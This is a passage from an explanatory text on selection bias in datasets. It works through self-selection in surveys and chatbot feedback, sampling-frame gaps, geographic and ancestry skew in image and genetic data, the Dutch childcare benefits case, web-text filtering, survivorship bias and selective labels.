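ρ is the correlation between inclusion and the outcome across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people got into the data, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

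In a random sample, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but it is tiny, typically about 1/√N. This is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. Self-selection removes that guarantee. Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about -0.005 for people's stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, the error would be

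-0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ -0.025

The survey would understate Trump's support by 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. But an analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than 0.1 points. Meng warns that collecting more data of this kind makes analysts more confident in wrong estimates.

In 2021, researchers could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States against the government's count of vaccinations. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, studied a survey that recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave. By late May, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers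 say* (2021), the Facebook survey put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the official figure was 53%. The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses, gave a more reliable estimate.

According to the formula, a ρ of only about 0.011 was enough to produce the 17-point error. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so f was about 0.001 and √((1 − f)/f) was about 32, and σ was 0.5. A random sample of nine people would typically be as accurate, which agrees with the finding by Bradley and colleagues that the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

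A correlation of only 0.011 can reflect a large difference in behaviour. Vaccinated people were 53% of adults and 70% of the survey. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a vaccinated adult was about twice as likely to appear in the survey as an unvaccinated one. The correlation is small only because nearly everyone in both groups was absent. If half of all adults had answered and the correlation had been the same, the error would have been about half a percentage point rather than 17. For a given correlation, the error depends on the share of the population in the data, which may be tiny even in a very large survey.

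Self-selection was only one cause of the error. The Facebook survey also had sampling bias, because people without Facebook accounts could not have answered it, and some respondents may have misreported whether they had been vaccinated. The survey teams had already weighted their results to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex, so those characteristics evidently did not capture whatever linked answering to vaccination.

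Other countries had similar problems. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while one with 2,700 was 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official figures. Twenty-nine differed significantly from those figures, and 24 of these were too high. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, so an analyst could not have safely corrected a new survey by assuming it had the usual bias.

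### Reviews, chatbot feedback and websites

Much of the data used to train and evaluate AI systems comes from people who volunteered it without thinking of themselves as participants. Product reviews, for example, leave out customers who never write reviews and people who never bought the product because they didn't expect to like it. Recommendation systems often make recommendations to these people.

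Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can ignore. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 16 positive votes and 20 negative ones. Only 44% of the feedback is positive, though 80% of users were satisfied.

A developer who knows this might still use the votes to compare two versions of the chatbot. If the new version satisfies 900 people and users vote at the same rates as before, it will get 18 positive votes and 10 negative ones, and its higher score of 64% will correctly identify it as better. But if the new version satisfies the same 800 people as before and only has a warmer manner, which leads 4% of them to vote, it will get 32 positive votes and 20 negative ones. Its score will rise to 62% even though no one is more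 satisfied. Training the model on such votes would reward it for getting satisfied users to vote.

The votes can also suffer from label bias, since someone who does not notice that an answer is wrong may give it a thumbs-up.

Website owners make a similar choice about the text used to train language models. They can use a file called robots.txt to specify what web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) may copy. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text appears in widely used training datasets, including C4, a large collection of web pages. In the year from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions put about 5% of C4's text completely off limits to crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Owners who object to crawling are evidently not a random sample of owners, so a developer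 who respects their wishes will be left with relatively more text from neglected sites.

These figures describe what owners asked for, not what is missing from any particular model, since a developer might ignore the file, use an older copy of the page or pay for a licence. Opt-outs are not always self-selection. A blogger who blocks crawlers from her own blog is deciding for herself, but a company that blocks them from a forum it runs excludes the words of thousands of people who had no say.

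### Choosing whether to disclose a group

Self-selection can affect a fairness audit even when the training data are complete. To compare how a hiring system treats different groups, an auditor has to know each applicant's group, and applicants may prefer not to say. The EU's AI Act provides for continued monitoring of hiring systems in use, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the only realistic legal basis for this monitoring is the applicant's freely given consent, which employers generally cannot obtain themselves because applicants may feel pressured to agree.

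They therefore propose that an independent organisation ask applicants for the information after the hiring decision. It would split each answer into two coded parts and give one to the employer. Neither organisation could read an answer alone, but their computers could jointly calculate fairness measures for whole groups. The employer would not learn who had answered.

This protects applicants, but those who answer may still differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people from each of two groups apply for jobs. The system shortlists 400 from group A and 300 from group B, so the equal opportunity difference is 10 percentage points. In group A, half of both the shortlisted and the rejected applicants disclose their group. In group B, 56% of the shortlisted applicants do so, but only 36% of the rejected ones. The auditor therefore sees 200 shortlisted applicants out of 500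 in group A and 168 out of 420 in group B. Both rates are 40%, so the auditor finds no gap.

The auditor could not detect this bias from a confidence interval. The interval for group B would run from about 35% to 45%, which excludes the true rate of 30%, because it accounts for sampling error but not for who chose to answer. The bias could also go the other way, since rejected applicants who suspect discrimination might be especially keen to have their group counted, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

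Asking applicants after the decision removes one reason for distrust, since their answers can no longer affect the result. But applicants then know the result when they choose whether to answer, and He and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how this affects their willingness to do so. They tested their software on 1,778,532 applications to a large European recruitment platform, using the age and gender that some candidates had volunteered and simulating the independent organisation. The test showed that the calculations are feasible on this scale, but did not measure how people who disclosed this information differed from those who did not.

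Weighting can remove some of the bias if disclosure depends only on facts the auditor already has, such as education. If disclosure depends on group membership itself, the auditor cannot tell from the data alone how large the bias is. He and colleagues suggest that the auditor could report the range of results possible under different assumptions about the people who did not answer, but they caution that this range may be too wide to act on.

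## How does sampling bias change who appears in a dataset?

Some people are missing from a dataset because nobody ever gave them the chance to be in it. This depends on two choices by the collector. The first is the frame, which is the list or source from which the collector can draw people. The second is the drawing rule, which determines whom the collector takes from the frame. A person has to pass both steps, so the first factor in the telephone survey's formula is itself a product:

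P(reached) = P(in the frame) × P(drawn | in the frame)

### Gaps in the frame

People outside the sampling frame have no chance of being selected, however carefully the collector draws from it. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a survey on teenagers' use of illegal drugs that covers only high school students, and so misses teenagers who have dropped out or study at home.

Suppose that 90% of teenagers are on a school's list and that 10% of those use drugs, compared with 30% of the teenagers who are not on any list. The true rate is 12%, but even a perfect survey of the schools will find 10%. In general,

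error = (share outside the frame) × (average inside − average outside)

which here is 0.1 × (10% − 30%) = −2 percentage points. Interviewing more pupils does not change either factor. The error is small if the frame misses few people, or if the people it misses resemble the rest. A collector can often check the first condition against a census, but rarely the second, because there are no data on the people outside.

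Sampling frames can also list people more than once. A household with two telephone lines is twice as likely to get a call from a survey that dials numbers at random. This is easy to fix by asking how many lines each household has and giving answers from households with two lines half the weight.

In machine learning, the sampling frame is often whatever data is available rather than a list. For a collection of captioned pictures, it may be every public web page that a crawler can find. For a medical model, it may be the patients of hospitals that keep electronic records and will share them. Shahbazi and colleagues call such material "found data" because data scientists usually have no control over how it was collected.

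### Drawing from the frame

Convenience sampling, the simplest way to choose a sample, takes whoever is easiest to reach. For example, psychologists recruit their own students, and a hospital's researchers use its own patients. The collector can't calculate anyone else's chance of being included, because the method never defined one.

Search terms are a less obvious way of selecting a sample. If a collector searches the web for pictures captioned "wedding dress", the results will come mostly from pages in English. They will also miss many Indian brides, whose captions may say "sari" or "lehenga" instead, even if the search engine covers those pages.

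Authorities often inspect the people they think most likely to have broken a rule. Amsterdam used past investigations to train a model that would decide which welfare applications to investigate, so caseworkers' earlier choices of whom to investigate shaped the dataset. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that the people in the training data looked quite different from the real population of applicants. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating.

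### Known and unknown selection probabilities

Unequal selection probabilities can be useful. Suppose a lender wants to study 100,000 borrowers, of whom 5,000 belong to a minority. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. If 60% of minority borrowers repay, an estimate of that rate from 50 people would typically be wrong by about 7 percentage points. The lender can instead deliberately oversample the minority by drawing 500 people from each group, which reduces the typical error for the minority to about 2 points.

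The combined sample now misrepresents borrowers as a whole. If 80% of majority borrowers repay, the sample's repayment rate is 70%, although the true rate is 79%. But the lender knows exactly how it drew the sample. Each minority borrower had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and each majority borrower a 1 in 190 chance, so the lender can count each minority record 10 times and each majority record 190 times:

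(500 × 10 × 0.6 + 500 × 190 × 0.8) / 100,000 = 0.79

The same method works for rare outcomes. A bank might keep every fraudulent transaction but only one in a thousand honest ones, so that its model has enough fraud to learn from. As long as the bank records this fraction, it can restore the original proportions later.

Oversampling by one characteristic can change how common another is in the sample. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that a sample drawn evenly by age may still misrepresent the proportion of pregnant people, because fewer people over 40 are pregnant. If 60% of the population is under 40 and the collector samples equal numbers of people under and over 40, the proportion of pregnant people will be lower in the sample than in the population. Weighting by age corrects this too, because the collector knows how age affected selection.

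A convenience sample has no known sampling fractions to record. The collector can only estimate selection probabilities afterwards, as researchers did for UK Biobank, and unmeasured traits can make the estimates wrong. The collector cannot weight people who had no chance of selection, because the data contain no records of them. To account for these people, the collector would have to assume that some of the people in the data can represent those outside the sampling frame.

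### Where pictures come from

In 2017, Shankar and colleagues found that ImageNet and Open Images, two popular collections of labelled photographs, came disproportionately from North America and Europe. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* reported that about 80% of the people in one standard set of face photographs, and 86% in another, had lighter skin.

Image datasets have since become much larger, and many are now gathered automatically from the web. Some newer datasets, such as Dollar Street and GeoDE, were designed to include pictures from many countries, but the large web datasets still represent countries very unevenly. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three that developers commonly use to train image models: Re-LAION, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions.

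The researchers chose 20 things found all over the world, such as houses, roads and flags, and took up to a million English captions mentioning each one. A language model picked out any place names, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned each caption to a country. A second program discarded pictures that did not show the thing in the caption. The language model's country assignments were right for 91% of the 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand.

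Among captions that mentioned a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. The three countries have about 5.6% of the world's people, and Africa has about 18.6%. Relative to population, places in those countries therefore appeared about 40 times as often as places in Africa.

In Re-LAION, the number of captions for a country correlated at 0.84 with the size of its economy, but at only 0.26 with its population. Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three datasets, so a developer who combined them would get more pictures but little more geographical variety.

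Language explains part of the pattern. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions in Re-LAION. The web therefore had many pictures of South America that the restriction to English had left out. A collector can change that restriction much more easily than the number of people who post photographs.

Population is not always the right comparison, since a landlocked country has no beaches to photograph. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues found statistics on how many each country had. They called a country under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the real things. By this measure, 47.5% of countries were under-represented for houses, and the average across all eight things was 33.8%. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented, while the United States was consistently over-represented.

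Countries with more pictures in Re-LAION were not always shown more fully. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges, while those from Mexico covered a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants.

These audits also have selection problems. About 55% of the Re-LAION captions did not identify a place, and the figure was 83% for kitchens and 20% for flags. Someone who photographs a kitchen in Ohio has little reason to mention the United States, while a traveller may name the country in every caption. Images with place names in their captions may therefore come from a different mix of countries than the rest.

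A caption also does not show who took the picture. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of five collections including DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions, warns that such figures measure which places the text mentions, not where the photographs or their contributors came from, so a British tourist's picture of Nairobi counts towards Kenya. This matters because web pictures of African countries often reflect Western rather than local perspectives, according to earlier research cited by Basu and colleagues.

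Which country appears most often can also depend on what the auditor counts. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched the captions of an earlier dataset for country names and the matching adjectives. The United States ranked third overall but first among pictures that showed a person, with 603,457. This search would miss a caption that mentioned Chicago but not the country. Basu and colleagues designed their method to catch such captions.

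### Whose genes and medical records

Medical datasets are easier to compare with a population because they contain people rather than pictures. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, analysed a catalogue of genome-wide association studies, which search people's DNA for variants linked to diseases and other traits. These are their figures for studies up to April 2025, with the ratio between the two shares added:

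| Ancestry | Share of study participants | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 87.0% | 9.0% | 9.7 |
| East Asian | 5.1% | 20.0% | 0.26 |
| African | 1.1% | 15.5% | 0.07 |
| South Asian and other Asian | 0.4% | 33.8% | 0.01 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio for a group is also its selection probability divided by the average selection probability:

P(A=a | S=1) / P(A=a) = P(S=1 | A=a) / P(S=1)

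Dividing one group's ratio by another's therefore shows how much more likely its members were to enter the data. Comparing people of European ancestry to people of African ancestry this way gives about 136. This figure compares appearances in studies rather than individuals. The catalogue counts people again when another study uses their data, which is why its total is about 1.83 billion participants and why popular sources such as UK Biobank greatly influence the figures.

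The imbalance has not shrunk as the field has grown. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the European share rose from 81% in 2016 to 86% in 2021. If researchers keep sampling from the same frames, new studies will mostly add more people like those already in the data.

Wang and colleagues also counted publications that used electronic health records. In 2024, about half concerned the United States or the United Kingdom, which together have 5.1% of the world's population. Africa, with 18.6% of the population, accounted for 2.5% of the publications, and South Asia, with 24.2%, accounted for 1.8%. These figures count papers rather than patients, and one paper may use a thousand records or several million, but they show where researchers can find usable data. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the late adoption of electronic records, a lack of money for digitisation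 and limited access to data. Patients whose clinic keeps paper files are outside the sampling frame, so better sampling from electronic records would not reach them.

All these comparisons use the whole world as the target population, and the same data would look much less lopsided for a model meant only for Britain. The comparisons also don't show whether a group's low share of the data makes predictions worse for that group.

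### The Dutch childcare benefits case

People who report suspicions help decide who appears in a dataset of suspected offenders. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021, may be an example. Favier and colleagues suspected that tip-offs had biased the data, and official documents support part of their account.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a risk classification model to choose applications for officials to review by hand. According to an official report, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal. The government has recognised about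 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected as victims, but 42,000 parents had already come forward when Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

The clearest account of the training data is a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). When the benefits office built the model in 2013, it used cases that officials had checked and corrected. These came from the predecessor of the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax administration's register of suspected fraud. The office later repeatedly retrained the model on the results of manual reviews. Some of these reviews were of people on a watch list, whose applications all went to an official. About half of the people the office had entered in the FSV were on that list.

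According to the letter, there was no automatic link between the FSV and the model, and the office took cases from the FSV's predecessor only at the start. People under suspicion could still enter the later training data through the watch list. Favier and colleagues make a stronger claim than the letter, describing the FSV as the dataset used to train the model.

The register contained tips from citizens, along with suspicions from officials and other sources. The benefits office filed tips in the same category as other fraud signals, so no one can tell from the categories alone how many cases began with a tip. The official documents also do not confirm the assumption that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals.

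If the assumption is right, the effect could have been large. Suppose 100,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 5% of the applications in each group are wrong. Tips lead officials to 2% of the wrong Dutch applications and 8% of the wrong non-Dutch ones, which gives them 100 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch cases. For comparison, they add a random 1% of the correct applications, or 950 Dutch and 95 non-Dutch. In the resulting dataset, 9.5% of Dutch applications are wrong and about 30% of non-Dutch ones. A model trained on it would learn that nationality predicts errors, even if officials had checked every case in the dataset perfectly.

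The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model used nationality and ruled the practice discriminatory in its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Whether an applicant was Dutch was one of several dozen indicators until October 2018, when the office removed it because it no longer helped to predict errors. The office said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes.

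People of foreign descent were also much more likely to come under scrutiny. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of selection by another's. The ratio for selection by the risk model was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018, and the ratio for being listed in the FSV was 5.25 and 3.90 in the same years. These figures don't show why selection was unequal. Biased tips, the model's use of nationality, or a real difference in how often applications contained errors could each produce such a gap.

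The labels may also have been misleading, which would be label bias rather than selection bias. Until October 2019, officials applied the rules so strictly that they could treat a whole application as unjustified because a parent had failed to pay a small part of the required contribution. A model trained on these decisions would have learned to flag such parents along with any real fraudsters.

A separate part of the fraud programme provides firmer evidence of selection by nationality. According to Amnesty International, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the authorities to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. An investigation like this finds errors made by Ghanaian parents but misses the same errors made by others. If the authorities had also reviewed a random sample of all applications, they could have compared error rates fairly.

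Data-driven fraud checks remain controversial in the Netherlands. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had called for a halt to such profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Signs of sampling bias

To check for sampling bias, an investigator can start by comparing each group's share of the dataset with its share in a census of the target population. A large difference shows that selection was unequal, but a low response rate can also cause this, so the collector may not be responsible. Comparing the census with the sampling frame, the list from which the survey draws people, helps separate the two causes. If 10% of a city's residents live in one district but only 4% of the addresses on the list are there, most of the district was missing before anyone could refuse to respond.

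Another sign of sampling bias is that most records come from a few places. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that mentioned a location. A medical dataset may list 10,000 patients who all attended one of ten hospitals. This need not be a problem if somebody chose the hospitals at random, as survey designers often do to save money. It is more worrying if the hospitals were included because they had suitable software or ties to the researchers.

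Clustering also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. With equal clusters of m people, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. For the ten hospitals, m is 1,000. Even if r is only 0.01, the 10,000 records are worth about 910 independent ones. Adding patients from the same hospitals would barely improve on this, and it would tell the researchers nothing about patients elsewhere.

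## How does exclusion remove people from a dataset?

Exclusion happens when a rule or an earlier decision keeps people out of the finished dataset, even though the collector found them and they were willing to take part. It is often easier to investigate than a gap in the sampling frame, because somebody usually wrote the rule down and may have kept the data it removed. For example, researchers can get the raw web pages behind a filtered text dataset and count what the filter removed.

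### When the selection probability is zero

Weighting can correct for unequal selection probabilities, but not for people whom a rule removed altogether. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and never lends to anyone without a credit history. Among the others, it approves a random share of each row:

| Credit history | Applicants | Approved | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 700 | 490 | 90% |
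| Short | 200 | 20 | 70% |
| None | 100 | 0 | 60% |

The true repayment rate is 83% across all applicants but 89% among the 510 who were approved. To correct for this, the lender can weight each borrower with a long history by 1/0.7 and each borrower with a short history by 10. This gives 770 repayments from 900 applicants, or 85.6%, which is the true rate for applicants with some credit history.

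The other 100 applicants had a selection probability of zero, so reweighting the rest cannot correct for their absence. The overall repayment rate is 77% if none of them would have repaid and 87% if all of them would have. The lender could assume that they resemble applicants with a short history, which gives 84%. That happens to be close to the true rate, but the lender could not have confirmed it from its own data.

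A model trained on these data will still score an applicant with no credit history, but only by extending the patterns it found among other people.

### Eligibility rules and deleted records

Most studies limit who can take part. UK Biobank, for example, invited nobody under 40, which isn't a problem for a model meant only for older people. A drug trial may turn away patients with failing kidneys because the drug could hurt them. This exclusion becomes a problem if doctors later want to use a model trained on the trial's data for patients with failing kidneys.

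Deleting incomplete records is also an eligibility rule, though analysts may think of it as data cleaning. It can turn small differences in how often groups leave fields blank into large differences in how many of their records remain. Suppose a form has 20 fields, and members of group A leave each one blank 2% of the time, independently of the others, while members of group B do so 5% of the time. Then 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of group A's forms are complete, compared with 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of group B's. If the groups started at the same size, group A now makes up 65% of the data and group B 35%.

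A field may also be blank because the question did not apply. If a loan form asks for a spouse's income and the analyst deletes every form with a blank, no unmarried applicants remain in the dataset.

*Fairness and Missing Values*, by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, examined this kind of deletion in three public datasets: Adult, the income data that Zadrozny used; records of criminal defendants in Florida; and the Titanic passenger list. In all three, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the values were missing completely at random. The researchers then compared how often different groups had a favourable recorded outcome, such as earning more than $50,000. In Adult, the gap between men and women was 19.9 percentage points among complete records but only 11.2 among incomplete ones. The researchers made two such comparisons in each dataset, and in all six the gap was smaller among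 the incomplete records.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the incomplete records fairer, but a smaller gap between men and women does not show that anyone treated these people better. Many of the missing values in Adult are occupations. People with no recorded occupation may often be out of work, in which case few men or women among them would earn over $50,000.

The incomplete records were also a small part of the data, 7.4% in Adult and 4.4% in the Florida file. By the paper's figures, deleting them widened the gap in five of the six comparisons, but always by less than one percentage point. In four of the six comparisons, a decision tree trained on all the records had a smaller gap in its predictions than one trained only on complete records, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

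An analyst can use imputation to keep people with missing data in the dataset, filling each blank with a plausible value such as the average. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this with six learning methods and found that it generally made the models more accurate, but greater accuracy usually came with a larger gap between groups.

The paper also found that two software packages for checking fairness, AIF360 and Fairness-Comparison, deleted incomplete records. An analyst could therefore run a fairness check without noticing that the software had first removed some people from the data.

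### Filters on web text and pictures

Developers of language models filter out much of the web text they collect. They have good reason to, since raw web pages include menus, placeholder text and pornography, which a model would learn to imitate. But filtering also affects whose writing the model learns from.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied the filters used to create C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's creators started from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed very short pages and pages that a program rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex".

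Dodge and colleagues isolated the effect of the word list by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every other filter. The list removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, and 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. The removed pages were therefore about 1,400 tokens long on average, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A rule that rejects a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages, because they have more chances to contain one.

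Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual categories, and the rest covered topics including medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be missing than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of what the list removed in these cases was unwanted material, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

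The researchers then estimated which dialect of English each page was most likely to be in:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These differences are large, but the word list was not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Pages in that dialect made up 0.07% of the finished collection. If the list removed 42% of them, they made up only about 0.11% before the list was applied. The rest of the shortage must have arisen earlier, from what people publish on the web or from the other filters. Part of it may also be measurement error, since the program that identified dialects was trained on tweets and may not recognise them as well on web pages. The figures also describe a page's dialect, which does not always indicate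 its author's identity.

Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use word lists like this one. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later collection whose creators filtered web addresses instead. They blocked 4.6 million domains and scored each address by the words in it, weighted by severity. This method can keep a page on a medical site that mentions sex, but it removes every page on a domain that was blocked by mistake. The creators also left out Wikipedia because they expected developers to add it from another source.

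Many developers also filter text for quality. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, and then discard pages with low scores. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters for quality or language on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. The researchers used these pages to identify the sites' topics and countries and, for sites run by individuals, the owners' occupations. They then applied each filter to another page from the same site.

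For most of the filters, the researchers simulated removing the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. A quality filter trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors and 25% of those by estate agents. When the researchers kept only the top 10% instead, the same filter kept 43% of the pages by game developers. The quality scores evidently depended partly on whether a page covered subjects popular on Reddit.

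Another filter used fixed rules about features such as length, repetition and symbols. It removed 42% of the pages by jewellery designers but only 16% of those by counsellors. Sites that sell or display things often rely on pictures, so a text filter can assess only their product names and prices.

The filters did not always favour people with more resources. The rule-based filter removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to prefer organisations' polished writing. They found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and the size of its economy. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got lower quality scores, but the relationship was weak, and a page's topic usually mattered more.

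The language filters consistently removed pages associated with Asia at higher rates than pages associated with other regions. One filter removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European pages. Many East Asian sites advertised industrial equipment, a topic that scored low in every region, but Asian pages still had the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic. Some filters misclassified the names of local people and places as another language. Others gave low scores to pages that had the same text in English and Chinese, although the English text was usable.

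The real losses could be larger. All the pages in the study had already passed one language filter, so Lucy and colleagues didn't count English pages that failed it. They also tested each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row. If each of two independent filters keeps 90% of one group's pages and 75% of another's, together they keep 81% and about 56%.

Developers filter pictures in a similar way. They often use a model called CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then discard the poor matches. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that this filtering removes data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

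Removing people from a training dataset does not always harm them. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather not have their work included, and that some website owners opt out for that reason. A quality filter does not account for these preferences, so it removes some people who would have agreed to be included and keeps some who would have refused. Heavy filtering can also hurt the developer, as in an earlier experiment cited by Lucy and colleagues, where discarding too much text with a quality filter made a language model worse at some tasks.

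### Survivors

Survivorship bias can arise even if nobody meant to exclude the missing people or firms. Suppose 1,000 new firms borrow heavily and another 1,000 cautiously. Five years later, 300 of the heavy borrowers are still trading and make an average profit of $80,000 a year, while 700 of the cautious firms are still trading and average $50,000. An analyst who collects data on existing firms will conclude that heavy borrowing is more profitable. But if every firm that closed had been losing $40,000 a year, the average across all 1,000 firms in each group was a loss of $4,000 for the heavy borrowers and a profit of $23,000 for the cautious ones. A model trained on the survivors would recommend the riskier strategy.

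An analyst who knows that the data include only survivors can sometimes reason about the missing cases. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage to returning planes to estimate how vulnerable different parts of an aircraft were. If returning planes rarely had holes in a certain part, a likely explanation was that planes hit there had crashed. This conclusion depended on an assumption about where the missing planes had been hit, since nobody could inspect them.

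### Selective labels

A lender's repayment records are selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for people whom someone had earlier decided to accept, search or treat. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases them.

This makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than people do. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the model is supposed to improve. If the model would release someone the judge jailed, the court has no outcome to show which decision was better.

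An analyst also cannot safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because a judge may have noticed something that is not in the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail even without such hidden information. For example, if all judges refuse bail to defendants with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants with that record to learn from.

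Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100. A strict judge releases 70 out of 100, and 14 of them fail to return. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the 20 that the model rates as most risky. That leaves 70, the same number that the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If 9 failed to return, the model chose better than the strict judge.

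Contraction does not require guessing what the jailed defendants would have done, and it works even if the judges relied on hidden information. But it can only test the model by having it jail more defendants from among those the most lenient judge released. The 10 defendants whom that judge jailed are left out of the comparison, even if the model would have released some of them. The method is also of little use when all the decision-makers are about equally strict.

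Another approach is to keep every selection probability above zero. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score could instead accept a random 2% of them and count each one 50 times. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, describe this strategy for university admissions, where a university sees grades only for the students it admitted. They warn that small probabilities make the results unstable. In the lender's case, a single unexpected default would count as 50.

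This kind of experiment can also harm people. A borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who never got the loan, and few people would want a court to release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. The case for exclusion is strong here, even though it leaves the decision-maker unable to check some of its mistakes.

### Fairness adjustments that do not carry over

A developer who suspects that past decisions were prejudiced may try to correct the model by setting a separate approval threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match, a method Hardt and colleagues proposed along with equal opportunity. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed that this can fail when the data contain only people whom the old decisions accepted. The rates match in the data but not in the target population, leaving a gap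 they call residual unfairness.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups who would repay a loan. In both groups, 500 of them have high credit scores, 300 have middling scores and 200 have low scores. In the past, the lender approved everyone in group A. In group B it was much stricter:

| People who would repay | High score | Middling score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all applicants | 500 | 300 | 200 |
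| Group A, in the data | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Group B, all applicants | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Group B, in the data | 400 | 100 | 0 |

The developer wants a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. In group A, this means approving people with middling or high scores, who make up 800 of the 1,000 good payers in the data. In group B, approving only people with high scores seems to be enough, because they make up 400 of the 500 good payers in the data. The equal opportunity difference in the data is zero.

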